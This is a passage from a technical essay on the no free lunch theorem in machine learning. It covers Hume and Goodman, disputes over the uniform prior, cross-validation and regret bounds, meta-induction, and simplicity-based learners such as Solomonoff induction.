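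Ebtekar and colleagues also consider whether evolution could have built up a good bias from nothing. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day brings one test number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. The first three tests are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor returns those correctly. If the starting population contained all functions in equal proportions, only 1 in 19 survivors passes a fourth test on a new number. This is the same rate as on the first day, so selection has not made the survivors any better at new numbers.

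This changes if the starting population is slightly uneven. Suppose one creature in a million starts with the rule "return the number unchanged" and the rest have random functions. If each day's number is new, only about one in 47 million of the random creatures is still alive after six days, while all the creatures with the right rule are. Creatures with the right rule now make up about 98% of the population, so about 98% of the population survives the seventh day.

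Ebtekar and colleagues think real starting populations were uneven in a helpful way, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so simple functions are more common from the start. This is plausible, but it depends on a fact about the physical world, as Wolpert's view requires.

### Hume and Goodman

Wolpert and Schaffer both linked their results to Hume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say the theorem corresponds to the first half of Hume's argument, which concerns logic, and note that the sceptical conclusion also needs the second half, which concerns experience. Ebtekar and colleagues' result about past problems fits the second half, because it shows that a record of success supports a forecast only for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past.

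*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that any method for deciding whether a set of assumptions is adequate must itself be chosen, so the regress continues. Foster Provost, a computer scientist, accepted this in a talk on the theorem. According to *Do you believe in induction?*, a summary of the talk, nobody can prove that a good general-purpose learner will succeed on the next problem, just as nobody can prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but people may still believe both for inductive reasons and be right.

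In *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, Lauc (2018) argues that the link to Hume is a mistake and that the theorems formalise a later puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman observed that any record fits many patterns, which continue in different ways. Every emerald examined so far fits "green", but also "green if examined before 2100, and blue otherwise". Someone sure that the future will resemble the past must still decide in which respect. Lauc's reading suits the mathematics well, because the theorem counts every continuation equally and does not single out any as the inductive one. The connection with Hume lies more in Wolpert and Schaffer's conclusion that nobody can justify a choice among the continuations.

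### The dispute over the uniform average

Critics object to weighting all targets equally. Rao, Gordon and Spears pointed out in 1995 that learning is impossible in a uniformly random universe, so all learners tie there. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, they propose weighting each target by its probability. Learners then tie only if the probabilities have certain symmetries, and the critics see no reason to expect that they do.

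Wolpert replies that the uniform average is a tool, not a belief about the world. In 2021 he called it a category error to read the theorems as resting on any assumption about what is likely. The trade-off between targets is beyond dispute as arithmetic, but the gains and losses balance only if every target has equal weight. Someone who doubts that the targets matter equally has no reason to care about the total.

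Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Provost argued in 2005 that researchers already make an assumption that answers the theorem. Their "weak assumption of machine learning" is that the process that presents people with problems does not present all of them equally often. Wolpert accepts this too, but, as the priors for the two unseen bowls show, it does not identify a good learner. Their "strong assumption" is that people know the distribution of problems, explicitly or implicitly, at least to a useful approximation. Giraud-Carrier (2008) connects it with the observation that most algorithms are developed for a particular class of problems that nobody defines. This is very close to Wolpert's remark about the travelling salesman problem, though he would add that the strong assumption needs support from outside mathematics.

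A textbook version of the objection, in artint.info's *Limitations*, is that people can learn, so the world cannot be random. Past success at learning is very strong evidence against a world that has been random up to now. But a world that has been orderly so far and becomes random tomorrow fits the same evidence. Most people rightly consider that unlikely, but they need a prior to do so.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think these critics concede too much. In 1996 Wolpert wrote that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true prior suits it. Critics who propose a non-uniform prior accept that burden but cannot justify their prior either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would put the burden on Wolpert, because the claim that all learners are equivalent depends on a uniform average that he has not defended. They also ask what a probability over targets means. If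 it is a rational degree of belief, philosophers and statisticians have long given up the idea that ignorance requires a uniform one. If it is a physical chance, as some of Wolpert's remarks suggest, nobody has explained what process generates targets or why it should treat them equally.

They also find the move to priors inconclusive, because a uniform average over priors needs a defence as much as a uniform average over targets does. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, the philosopher Schurz (2023) describes the average over priors as a uniform prior at a second level, which yields a uniform prior at the first. This matches the calculation above, in which each target ends up with a probability of 1/T. So Wolpert's version with priors is not independent support for treating learners as equal.

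The word "uniform" is also ambiguous. Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every pattern of labels. One could instead give equal weight to every proportion of tasty bowls, from none to all, and then equal weight to the patterns within each proportion. Under the first average, the next bowl still has a 1/2 probability of being tasty after six tasty bowls in a row, so no one can learn from the earlier bowls. Under the second, the probability rises from 1/2 to 7/8, by a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

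Wolpert took Schurz to be recommending the second kind of prior. He objected that statistical physics gives equal probability to every microscopic arrangement of a system, not to every overall proportion, and that thousands of experiments support this. Schurz denies recommending that prior and replies that the physics concerns objective frequencies, while the dispute is about what to believe before seeing evidence. The physics shows that a uniform distribution over patterns can describe real systems, such as the particles of a gas, but it gives little reason to apply one to photographs or loan repayments.

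The objections weaken the claim that all learners are equal on average, since anyone who rejects the uniform average can reject that claim. They do not affect Wolpert's more modest point, which does not depend on averaging. For any prior that favours one learner over another, there is a prior that favours the other, and we cannot determine which to believe by mathematics alone.

### What holds without any average

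Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that does not use a prior: for any learner that uses data alone, some situation exists in which it does badly and another such learner does well. The worst-case theorem is one version, and the oatmeal example gives a simpler one. After seeing any six labelled bowls, the learner guesses the labels of the other two. If both true labels are the opposite of its guesses, it is wrong about both, while a learner that always returns that particular labelling is right about both. So the bias that every such learner needs makes it fail on some problems that another learner could solve. The argument does not show that anyone will meet those problems.

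In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves stronger results of this kind for methods that predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. A method succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every method has what Belot calls an evil twin, which succeeds only on sequences where the method fails. One such twin always predicts the opposite digit, so it is wrong every time once the method stops making mistakes.

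Each method also succeeds on relatively few sequences. Once a method stops making mistakes, its predictions match the rest of the sequence, so the method and a finite opening stretch together determine the whole sequence. A numbered list can include every finite stretch but not every infinite sequence, so each method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

Still, some of these methods are better than others. For any method T, there is a sequence that T gets wrong at every step, because each digit is the one T does not predict. A new method can predict this sequence for as long as the data agree with it, and switch to T permanently at the first disagreement. The new method succeeds wherever T does, and also on the sequence that defeats T. The philosopher Hilary Putnam concluded from a construction of this kind that there can be no cleverest learning machine,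 because it is always possible to build a better one. The improvement does not change a uniform average, which gives zero weight to any set of sequences that fits in a numbered list.

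## The view that a learner is justified relative to the models it is given

Wolpert's argument treats a learner as a function with one input, the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call such a learner data-only, and argue that many standard learners are instead model-dependent, meaning that they also need a second input, such as a model class. The user openly chooses the bias each time by supplying the models, so the learner should be judged by how well it does with those models.

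### Learners with two inputs

Empirical risk minimisation returns the rule in a given class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. It returns a temperature rule if it is given the four temperature rules for oatmeal, and a smell rule if it is given four smell rules.

Bayesian updating needs a prior. Suppose one hypothesis is that 90% of hot bowls and 10% of cold bowls are tasty, and a rival hypothesis is that 90% of smelly bowls and 10% of odourless bowls are tasty. If someone gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, then tastes a hot, odourless bowl and likes it, the probability of the temperature hypothesis rises to 90%. If they had started with 1% for the temperature hypothesis and 99% for its rival, the same observation and updating rule would have raised it to only about 8%.

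Cross-validation needs a second input besides the data, a list of candidates. If the second input of any of these three methods is fixed, the method becomes a learner that takes only data, and the no free lunch theorem applies to it. Empirical risk minimisation fails with temperature rules when tastiness depends on smell, but succeeds with smell rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore attribute the failure to the class of rules, not to the method.

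Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers with similar views of induction. Elliott Sober argued that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, Hume was wrong to conclude that one assumption, such as "nature is uniform", underlies them all. A doctor who expects a drug to help the next patient assumes something about human bodies, and an engineer who expects a beam to hold assumes something about steel. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think machine learning works the same way, so its users do not need a general theory of which targets the world favours.

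### A bound for choosing among candidates

Learning theory can then compare two ways of using the same candidates. Suppose someone has K finished prediction rules and n held-out examples that were not used to train them. The examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases.

1. Take one rule. Each held-out example is like a toss of a coin that lands on "mistake" with a probability equal to the rule's risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the held-out error falls more than ε below the risk with probability at most e^(−2nε²).
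2. The probability that this happens to at least one of the K rules is at most the sum of the K probabilities, K·e^(−2nε²).
3. Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε:

ε = √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule's risk exceeds its held-out error by more than ε. Step 2 is needed because the rule with the lowest held-out error may rank first partly by luck. The bound holds for all K rules at once, so it also holds for whichever one the user picks.

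With 1,000 held-out examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 5.1 percentage points for ten candidates, 7.0 for a thousand and 9.2 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of K, the number of candidates.

The same calculation limits how far a held-out error can rise above the risk, so with ten candidates there is at least a 90% chance that every held-out error is within 5.1 points of the true risk. Suppose this holds, and that the best candidate has a risk of 10% and the worst 40%. The best candidate's held-out error is then at most 15.1%. Cross-validation picks the rule with the lowest held-out error, so the rule it picks also has a held-out error of at most 15.1%, and its risk is at most 20.3%. Anti-cross-validation picks the rule with the highest held-out error, which has a risk of at least 29.7%.

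Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a tighter bound that holds on average. The average risk of the rule that cross-validation picks is at most √(ln K / (2n)) above that of the best candidate, or 3.4 points in this example. Anti-cross-validation comes within 3.4 points of the worst candidate on average. Cross-validation can therefore do worse than anti-cross-validation by at most 3.4 points on average, but it can do better by nearly the whole gap between the best and worst candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that to call the two equally justified would be "an aberration".

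Their proof uses a single split, with half the data for training the candidates and the other half for testing them. Full cross-validation repeats this with the parts exchanged, which changes only the constant in the bound as long as the number of parts stays fixed.

The bound also covers empirical risk minimisation, with training examples in place of held-out ones, provided the user chose the class before seeing the data. The earlier guarantee for the four temperature rules needed 44 examples, but it assumed one of the rules was perfect. Without that assumption, it takes about 220 examples to bring every rule's risk within 10 points of its training error with 95% probability.

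### Why the bound does not contradict the theorem

By the theorem, cross-validation and anti-cross-validation perform equally well on average over all targets, while the bound favours cross-validation for every target on which the candidates differ enough. The two results also measure error differently, since the theorem ignores inputs from the training set, but this does not explain their disagreement when there are many possible inputs, because the two measures are then nearly equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million examples, the measures differ by less than about one in a million on average.

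They explain that the candidates are nearly useless under a uniform average. Cross-validation does almost as well as the best candidate, and its opposite does almost as badly as the worst. If both methods average 50% error, the best and worst candidates must also average close to 50%.

For example, suppose there are a million kinds of bowl and the candidates are "always tasty" and "always not tasty". If all targets are equally likely, the share of tasty bowls is almost certainly between 49.8% and 50.2%, so neither candidate is much better than a coin toss. Now suppose exactly half the bowls are tasty, and 520 of 1,000 held-out bowls are. Cross-validation chooses "always tasty", but only 49.998% of the remaining bowls are tasty, so anti-cross-validation is more accurate by 0.004 percentage points. In the earlier example with six bowls, it could be more accurate by 40 points only because three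 of the six were already known, which left the others unlike the sample.

Wolpert's objection to guarantees that fix the target and average over the data applies here too. A user cannot infer from the bound how probable it is that the rule they have chosen is good. But the bound does give a reason to adopt one procedure over another before the data arrive, and choosing between cross-validation and its opposite is a choice of this kind.

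### What the justification leaves open

If every candidate is bad, cross-validation finds the least bad of them. With ten rules whose risks lie between 45% and 50%, the bound on the average risk is 48.4%. Ebtekar and colleagues see this as the central weakness of classical learning theory. The size of a class doesn't show whether it contains a good rule, as in their example of the line and the cubic, so the theory relies on human judgement to choose the class and cannot explain that judgement.

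Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a full justification of a prediction must also justify the model class. The justification of the class may rest on earlier inferences, which rest on others, and this regress soon goes beyond machine learning to Hume's problem of induction. They also accept that their view does not explain why people choose classes so well in practice. They claim only that whoever has reason to trust the class also has reason to trust empirical risk minimisation with that class.

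The bound is also too loose to be useful if there are too many candidates. A researcher choosing which of 1,000 variables to include in a model has 2^1000 possible subsets, and with 1,000 held-out examples the margin ε is 59 percentage points. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend other methods for such problems, such as penalising models that use many variables.

Bayesian updating has a different weakness. If none of the hypotheses is true, its probabilities may never settle on one that would still predict well, however much data arrives. Empirical risk minimisation avoids this problem because its guarantee does not require any rule in the class to be true. When one of the hypotheses is true, under mild conditions the user can choose a prior so that the Bayesian probabilities concentrate on it as data accumulate.

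Neural networks are harder to fit into this account. The class of functions a large network can represent is too broad to express a useful bias, and much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that in deep learning "there is no crisp separation between inductive bias and learning algorithm". This limits their argument for empirical risk minimisation, since the user no longer chooses the bias by choosing a class. The bound for held-out data still applies however the networks were trained, and it depends on the number of trained networks being compared, not the number of weights in each.

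The most important condition is that the held-out examples come from the same source as future cases. A spam filter that misclassifies 5% of last year's mail may do much worse if people change their minds about whether newsletters are spam. One could object that cross-validation is therefore biased too, because it assumes that the evidence is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, but reply that this assumption is part of the problem the method was designed to solve, so their justification is relative to the problem statement as well as to the candidates.

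### A guarantee for any sequence

Another guarantee in learning theory does not need this condition. It concerns a forecaster who makes a sequence of predictions and compares the results with those of other forecasters on the same sequence. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best member of the comparison set.

Suppose each forecaster gives a probability for tomorrow's event. A forecaster's log loss, in bits, is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. The loss is 0 bits if they gave it 100%, 1 bit if 50%, and 2 bits if 25%.

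A mixture combines several forecasters. Forecaster i starts with a weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1. Each day the mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. The mixture then multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the actual event, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayesian updating, with forecasters in place of hypotheses.

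The bound follows in three steps.

1. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them. A forecaster's total log loss is therefore log₂(1/P), where P is the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual events.
2. The product for the mixture is the weighted sum of the members' products, w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + and so on. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least w_i·P_i for every member i.
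3. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss is at most member i's total loss plus log₂(1/w_i).

A mixture of eight equally weighted members loses at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits more than its best member over the whole sequence, however long the sequence is. The proof requires no assumptions about where the data come from, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses every event to make the mixture fail.

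For example, suppose one of the eight gives 90% to the actual event every day and the other seven always give 50%. The best member's weight rises from 12.5% to 73% after five days and 98% after ten. After 100 days the best member has lost 15.2 bits, the mixture 18.2 and each of the others 100. After 1,000 days the mixture has still lost only 3 bits more than the best member, or 0.003 bits a day.

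The mixture has this protection because it can hedge. Ebtekar and colleagues show that no such bound holds for someone who must make definite yes-or-no guesses and loses a point for each mistake. If the guesses follow a fixed rule, an opponent can predict each one and make it wrong. After 100 rounds the guesser has made 100 mistakes, while the better of "always yes" and "always no" has made at most 50.

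### Meta-induction

*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) uses a related bound to answer Hume's skepticism about induction. Hans Reichenbach had argued that induction is the best available way to predict, even if nobody can show that it will succeed. But he could not rule out that someone using another method, such as a clairvoyant, would do better. Schurz therefore applies induction to methods of prediction instead of events. A meta-inductivist weights the predictions of all the available methods according to their past success. If a clairvoyant predicted better than scientists, the meta-inductivist would come to follow the clairvoyant.

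A meta-inductivist who simply copies the method with the best record can fail badly. Suppose there are two methods, and each day the one the meta-inductivist copies is wrong and the other is right. After 100 days the meta-inductivist has made no correct predictions, but the two methods have made 100 between them, so the better one has made at least 50.

Schurz instead recommends a weighted average in which the weights grow exponentially with past success. It applies to predictions between 0 and 1 and to any convex loss between 0 and 1, which means a loss for which averaging two predictions is never worse than averaging their losses. With m methods and n rounds, the success rate of the average falls short of the best method's by at most

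1.77·√(ln m / n).

With eight methods, this bound is 8 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 2.6 after 10,000. When each prediction must be yes or no, Schurz proposes a group of meta-inductivists who divide their guesses in proportion to the weights. The guarantee then applies to the group's average, with an extra loss from rounding of at most 5 percentage points for a group of ten.

Schurz's answer to Hume has two parts. First, the bound justifies meta-induction without appeal to experience. Second, scientific methods have so far predicted better than their rivals, so a meta-inductivist has reason to keep favouring them. Schurz says this avoids Hume's circle because the first part does not rely on induction. He claims only that meta-induction is close to the best available method, which may itself be poor.

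### Wolpert's objection

Wolpert accepts the mathematical results about regret but denies that they solve Hume's problem. The no free lunch theorem also applies to the meta-inductivist, whose average performance over all sequences is therefore no better than that of any other method.

A two-day weather example shows how this fits with low regret. One forecaster always gives rain a probability of 100%. A cautious forecaster gives rain 50% on the first day, and on the second day gives 75% to whatever happened on the first. Each day, a forecaster's loss is the probability it gave to the weather that did not happen.

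| Weather | Loss of "always rain" | Loss of the cautious forecaster | Loss of the better of "always rain" and "always dry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain, rain | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| rain, dry | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| dry, rain | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| dry, dry | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest regret | 2 | 0.75 | |

The two forecasters have the same average loss, but the cautious one never falls more than 0.75 behind the better of the two fixed forecasts, while "always rain" can fall 2 behind. Wolpert answers, as he does for cross-validation, that this head-to-head distinction is no reason to prefer the cautious forecaster if only expected loss matters. Someone who expects the weather to change every day should prefer "always rain", and someone who expects it to stay the same should prefer the cautious forecaster.

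Wolpert adds that the guarantees are weak for real science. Scientists usually consider only a few theories at a time and do not switch between them after every new observation as the meta-inductivist does.

Schurz replies that a uniform prior over infinite sequences rules out success from the start, because it gives probability zero to the set of worlds in which his method beats inferior ones, even though that set is uncountable. He sees no reason to exclude these worlds, since they are the ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance. He also argues that a small short-run regret is worth accepting in order to do well when events are regular and avoid large losses when they are not.

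This reply gives people who have no prior they trust, and who want to avoid falling far behind the best available method, a good reason to use meta-induction. It gives no reason to people who have a prior and care only about expected loss, so Wolpert's point about decision theory stands. The disagreement is about what a rational person should aim for, and neither the theorem nor the regret bound can settle that.

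### Which methods count

Schurz also answers Wolpert's example of a prior that favours anti-cross-validation. He says that the meta-inductivist in this example has no access to the winning method. His guarantee covers only accessible methods, whose predictions and track records the meta-inductivist can see. If anti-cross-validation is accessible, the meta-inductivist can add it to the list and will soon do almost as well. In the mixture of eight forecasters, adding a ninth and weighting all nine equally would raise the maximum regret from 3 bits to 3.17.

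No list can include every method, since Putnam's argument that one can always build a better learning machine applies to mixtures too. Schurz thinks this does not matter, because a method that nobody can consult is useless. He allows the list to grow over time, as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially.

Ebtekar and colleagues develop the idea of accessibility further. They count a method as inaccessible if, for example, it depends on already knowing next year's sports results. Doing worse than such a method is no failing, because nobody could have used it. The forecaster must still choose how much weight to give each accessible method. If a method has a weight of one in a million, the mixture can end up about 20 bits behind it, which is negligible over a million predictions but serious over fifty. The weights are therefore an inductive bias too. Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving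 more weight to methods that a short program can describe, where the program may use all the information the forecaster already has.

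## The view that one learner with a preference for simplicity suits most real problems

Goldblum and colleagues argue that although almost all possible labellings have no pattern, real ones are far simpler, and that neural networks also prefer simple functions. They conclude that the no free lunch theorem should play no part in choosing a model.

### Why random labels have no short description

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs a given object. A string of a million 1s has a very short program. A typical record of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of n − k digits or fewer. So fewer than one string in 2^(k−1) has a program at least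 k digits shorter than the string. For k = 20 that is one in 524,288, however long the strings are.

The same counting applies to labels. With C possible labels, a list of n labels takes n·log₂ C bits to write out in full. A classifier that predicts the labels well can reduce this number, because arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, stores a label in about log₂(1/p) bits if the classifier gave it probability p. Someone who has the inputs, the classifier and these bits can recover every label.

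Listing the labels of 50,000 photographs in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. If a classifier gives 90% probability to each correct label, coding the labels with its predictions takes about 7,600 bits. The classifier therefore compresses the labels as long as its own description takes less than about 158,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes.

Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no free lunch theorem of their own:

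1. Let K be the length of a classifier's shortest description. The classifier and the coded labels together describe the labels in K bits, plus the classifier's total log loss, plus a small overhead.
2. By counting, random labels have no description shorter than n·log₂ C − log₂(1/δ) − 3 bits, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. So with that probability, every classifier has an average log loss of at least log₂ C − (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c)/n bits per label, where c is a small constant that depends on the language.

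Suppose a classifier that takes a million bits to describe assigns one of two labels to each of 100 million random examples. Its average loss is at least 0.99 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing by coin toss, so it can label at most about 56% of the examples correctly. With ten billion examples, the limit falls to about 50.6%.

Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one concerns the examples the classifier trained on. A classifier of limited size cannot fit a long enough list of random labels. A network can memorise random labels, but its description must then be about as long as the list.

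### Whether real data are simple

Goldblum and colleagues first compressed raw data with an ordinary file compressor. A collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393 megabytes, but the same data in shuffled order shrank only to 837 megabytes, so the text has structure, as expected. The theorem concerns labels, so their experiments on labels matter more.

They trained fully connected networks on tables of data and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. To keep the description of each network short, they let training adjust only a few hundred to a few thousand numbers and stored those numbers at low precision. The program that rebuilt the network took about 2.5 kilobytes. They also gave every class in the tables the same number of examples, so that a network could not succeed by guessing the most common label. For most of the tables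 and both sets of photographs, the network and the coded labels together took much less space than the full list of labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

In another test they turned tables of data, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into pictures with one pixel for each feature, and gave them to a convolutional network. The network's main assumption, that neighbouring pixels are related, was false for these pictures. It still predicted well, and a bound based on the size of the compressed network accounted for most of its accuracy.

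This is good evidence that a poorly matched network can still learn something useful. It is weaker evidence that one learner is enough, because a learner can beat chance on every table and still lose to a better-suited learner. In the comparison by Grinsztajn and colleagues, ensembles of decision trees did better than neural networks on tabular data. Public datasets are probably a favourable sample, since people rarely publish one that no method can predict. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically that real data are simple.

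### Whether networks prefer simple answers

A learner benefits from the simplicity of data only if it is biased towards simple data. To test whether language models have this bias, the same researchers measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave to number sequences generated by short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8 and 15 as i counts up from 0. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, and larger versions gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did.

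GPT-3 was trained on human text, where simple sequences are common, so this result could be due to the data, the architecture or both. The researchers therefore generated sequences of two symbols with untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model. Among sequences of length ten, simple ones such as 0000000000 appeared far more often than they would by chance.

The effect almost disappeared in longer sequences. For these, they measured complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence by repeating. For sequences of length 100, the average complexity was 98.4 with coin tosses, 98.0 with untrained GPT-2, and between 46 and 61 with trained GPT-2. The gap between coin tosses and untrained GPT-2 is too consistent to be chance, but it is tiny. In this test, nearly all of the preference for repetition came from training. The measure detects only exact repetition, so an untrained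 network may favour other kinds of simplicity.

### Flexible models with soft preferences

Andrew Wilson, who worked on these experiments, draws practical advice from them in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that designers should choose a very flexible model and add a soft preference for simple solutions, rather than put hard limits on what the model can represent.

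Wilson's main example fits a curve made of powers of x, up to x¹⁵. The penalty on each coefficient grows with the power. If it doubles each time, a coefficient on x¹⁵ is penalised 16,384 times as much as the same coefficient on x. If the points lie on a line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a line. If they follow a complicated curve, the better fit outweighs the penalty on the higher powers. Wilson tried this on three target functions with training sets of different sizes. At every size, the penalised curve did at least as well as both an unpenalised curve with the same powers and a parabola.

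Goldblum and colleagues had run a similar test, but they made the penalty ten times weaker for their most complicated target, so a person was still adjusting the bias to the task. All of their targets were also smooth. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a preference for low powers works very badly for a function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, although that function is easy to describe.

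Soft preferences can also replace built-in symmetries. Wilson cites work on molecules, whose properties stay the same when they rotate. A network with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often did as well as one with the symmetry built in. It did much better on data that had the symmetry only approximately or not at all.

Wilson's theoretical support is a version of the earlier bound for a finite class. Each rule h gets a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

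risk ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

If a rule's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, shorter rules have tighter guarantees. With a million examples and δ = 5%, the last term of the bound is 5.3 percentage points for a network that compresses to one kilobyte, however many parameters it had before compression.

The guarantee is weak for any rule without a short description. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a soft preference prevents underfitting, because the model class contains nearly everything, but that it prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem.

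### Choosing and blending models

A preference for simplicity might still leave people to choose the architecture. Goldblum and colleagues argue that cross-validation can make this choice too. Suppose someone compares 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and wants 99% confidence. The paper puts the gap between held-out error and risk at under 3.4 percentage points, but its own formula gives a smaller figure:

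√((ln 10⁸ + ln 100) / 40,000) = 2.4 percentage points.

The paper also claims that tens of thousands of examples would be enough to choose among all models that a very short program can describe, since 280 characters of code can define a strong image classifier. This estimate is too optimistic. At eight bits per character, 280 characters are 2,240 bits, and the same formula gives a gap of about 20 points with 20,000 examples. Reducing the gap to 5 points takes about 310,000 examples.

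They also tried to build a single learner for small and large datasets by combining GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, with ViT, a large transformer for images. The blend added the two networks' outputs, weighted c for ViT and 1 − c for GoogLeNet. They learned c during training, with a penalty on c² so that the blend would use ViT only where it improved the fit. The table gives accuracy on new images.

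| Dataset | Training images | GoogLeNet | ViT | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 93.8% | 72.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 75.2% | 48.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million | 69.8% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The blend matched the better network on two datasets and fell 3.2 points short on CIFAR-100. A second blend, which used the transformer Swin in place of ViT, either beat the better network or came within half a point of it on each of the three datasets. So one procedure did nearly as well as a good choice of architecture, but it required training and running two networks. The researchers also used knowledge about the tasks when they picked two networks they knew to be good at different data sizes.

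### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor with the most general possible preference for short descriptions. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a coin for each digit. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l). The weight of a sequence x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

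M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The learner predicts the digit that follows a sequence x by comparing the weight of x followed by 0 with the weight of x followed by 1. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, explains that this method combines Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

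This is a reason to prefer the line in the earlier example, where a learner knows that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The rival cubic's formula contains the numbers 4, 8 and 11. Each is one of 19 possible values, so specifying all three takes about 12.7 extra bits, and the cubic's weight is roughly 1/6,859 of the line's. The line also fits from the first observation, whereas nobody would think of this cubic before seeing all three.

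Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture of all programs, so the mixture bound on regret applies. Its total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the length of that predictor's program in bits. This limit is highest for specialised methods, whose programs are long because they contain a lot of background knowledge.

### Simplicity relative to what a learner can reach

Ebtekar and colleagues reduce this penalty by letting programs use everything the learner has access to, such as its files, software and the internet. They call this the learner's information vantage point. From a good vantage point, a short program can refer to something long, as a command to download the text of *Hamlet* does. The transformer architecture is easy to reach today but appeared inaccessible in 1960.

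Their main theorem compares the resulting predictor with any rival. Let q be the learner's information and p the rival's full code. M_q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q produces output that begins with x, and M_pq(x) is the same probability with access to both p and q. Then, on any sequence x,

loss with q − loss of the rival ≤ log₂ M_pq(x) − log₂ M_q(x) + a constant.

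The right-hand side is how many more bits the rival's code saves than q does in describing the data. The constant depends only on the choice of universal computer.

Suppose x is a record of 1,000 coin tosses. Solomonoff's predictor loses about 1,000 bits on it. A predictor whose code contains the record loses none, and the theorem allows this gap because the code holds 1,000 bits of information about x. Another predictor's code might contain a million random digits unrelated to the tosses. A bound based on program length would allow it an advantage of up to a million bits over Solomonoff's predictor, but the new bound allows almost none.

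A second theorem shows that, on average, a random procedure carried out by a program of r bits cannot create code with more than about r bits of information about the data beyond what q contains. A learner could therefore do much worse than a rival only if the learner had no way to build that rival.

The result does not imply that the predictions will be accurate. If the data are random, the learner does badly, but so does every rival it could have built. Ebtekar and colleagues base their case on regret, which measures how much worse a learner does than its rivals. This distinguishes them from Goldblum and colleagues, whom they ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" Ebtekar and colleagues' result about learning from past problems implies that past success with simple models cannot answer that question.

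They also think that modern AI systems approximate this predictor. One reason is a proof that wide networks with random weights compute the functions of much narrower networks unusually often. They leave open whether this preference extends to short programs in general, and how it affects ordinary training.

### Objections

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a language had the cubic as a single built-in symbol and made the line awkward to write, the cubic would count as simpler than the line. Complexities in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them. That difference is negligible for large datasets, but for small ones it can determine which hypothesis counts as simplest. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that predictions from different languages converge as data accumulate, but that computable approximations to them,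 which are the only versions that can be run, do not always converge.

One can even present any prior as a preference for simplicity. For the two unseen bowls of oatmeal, a prior might put 70% on "both not tasty" and 10% on each other possibility. A code can give the favoured case 1 bit and the others 4 bits each, which makes the favoured case the "simplest". Another code can do the same for "both tasty". Ebtekar and colleagues accept that "simplicity" can stand for any preference, so they replace it with accessibility and include every language the learner knows in q. Their answer works for regret, but gives no reason to expect accessible methods to be accurate.

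**Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable.** Putnam's construction also applies here. For any computable predictor, a program can always output the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit per digit, while a rival that runs the program loses nothing. Any predictor with bounded regret against every computable rival, including Solomonoff's, must therefore be uncomputable.

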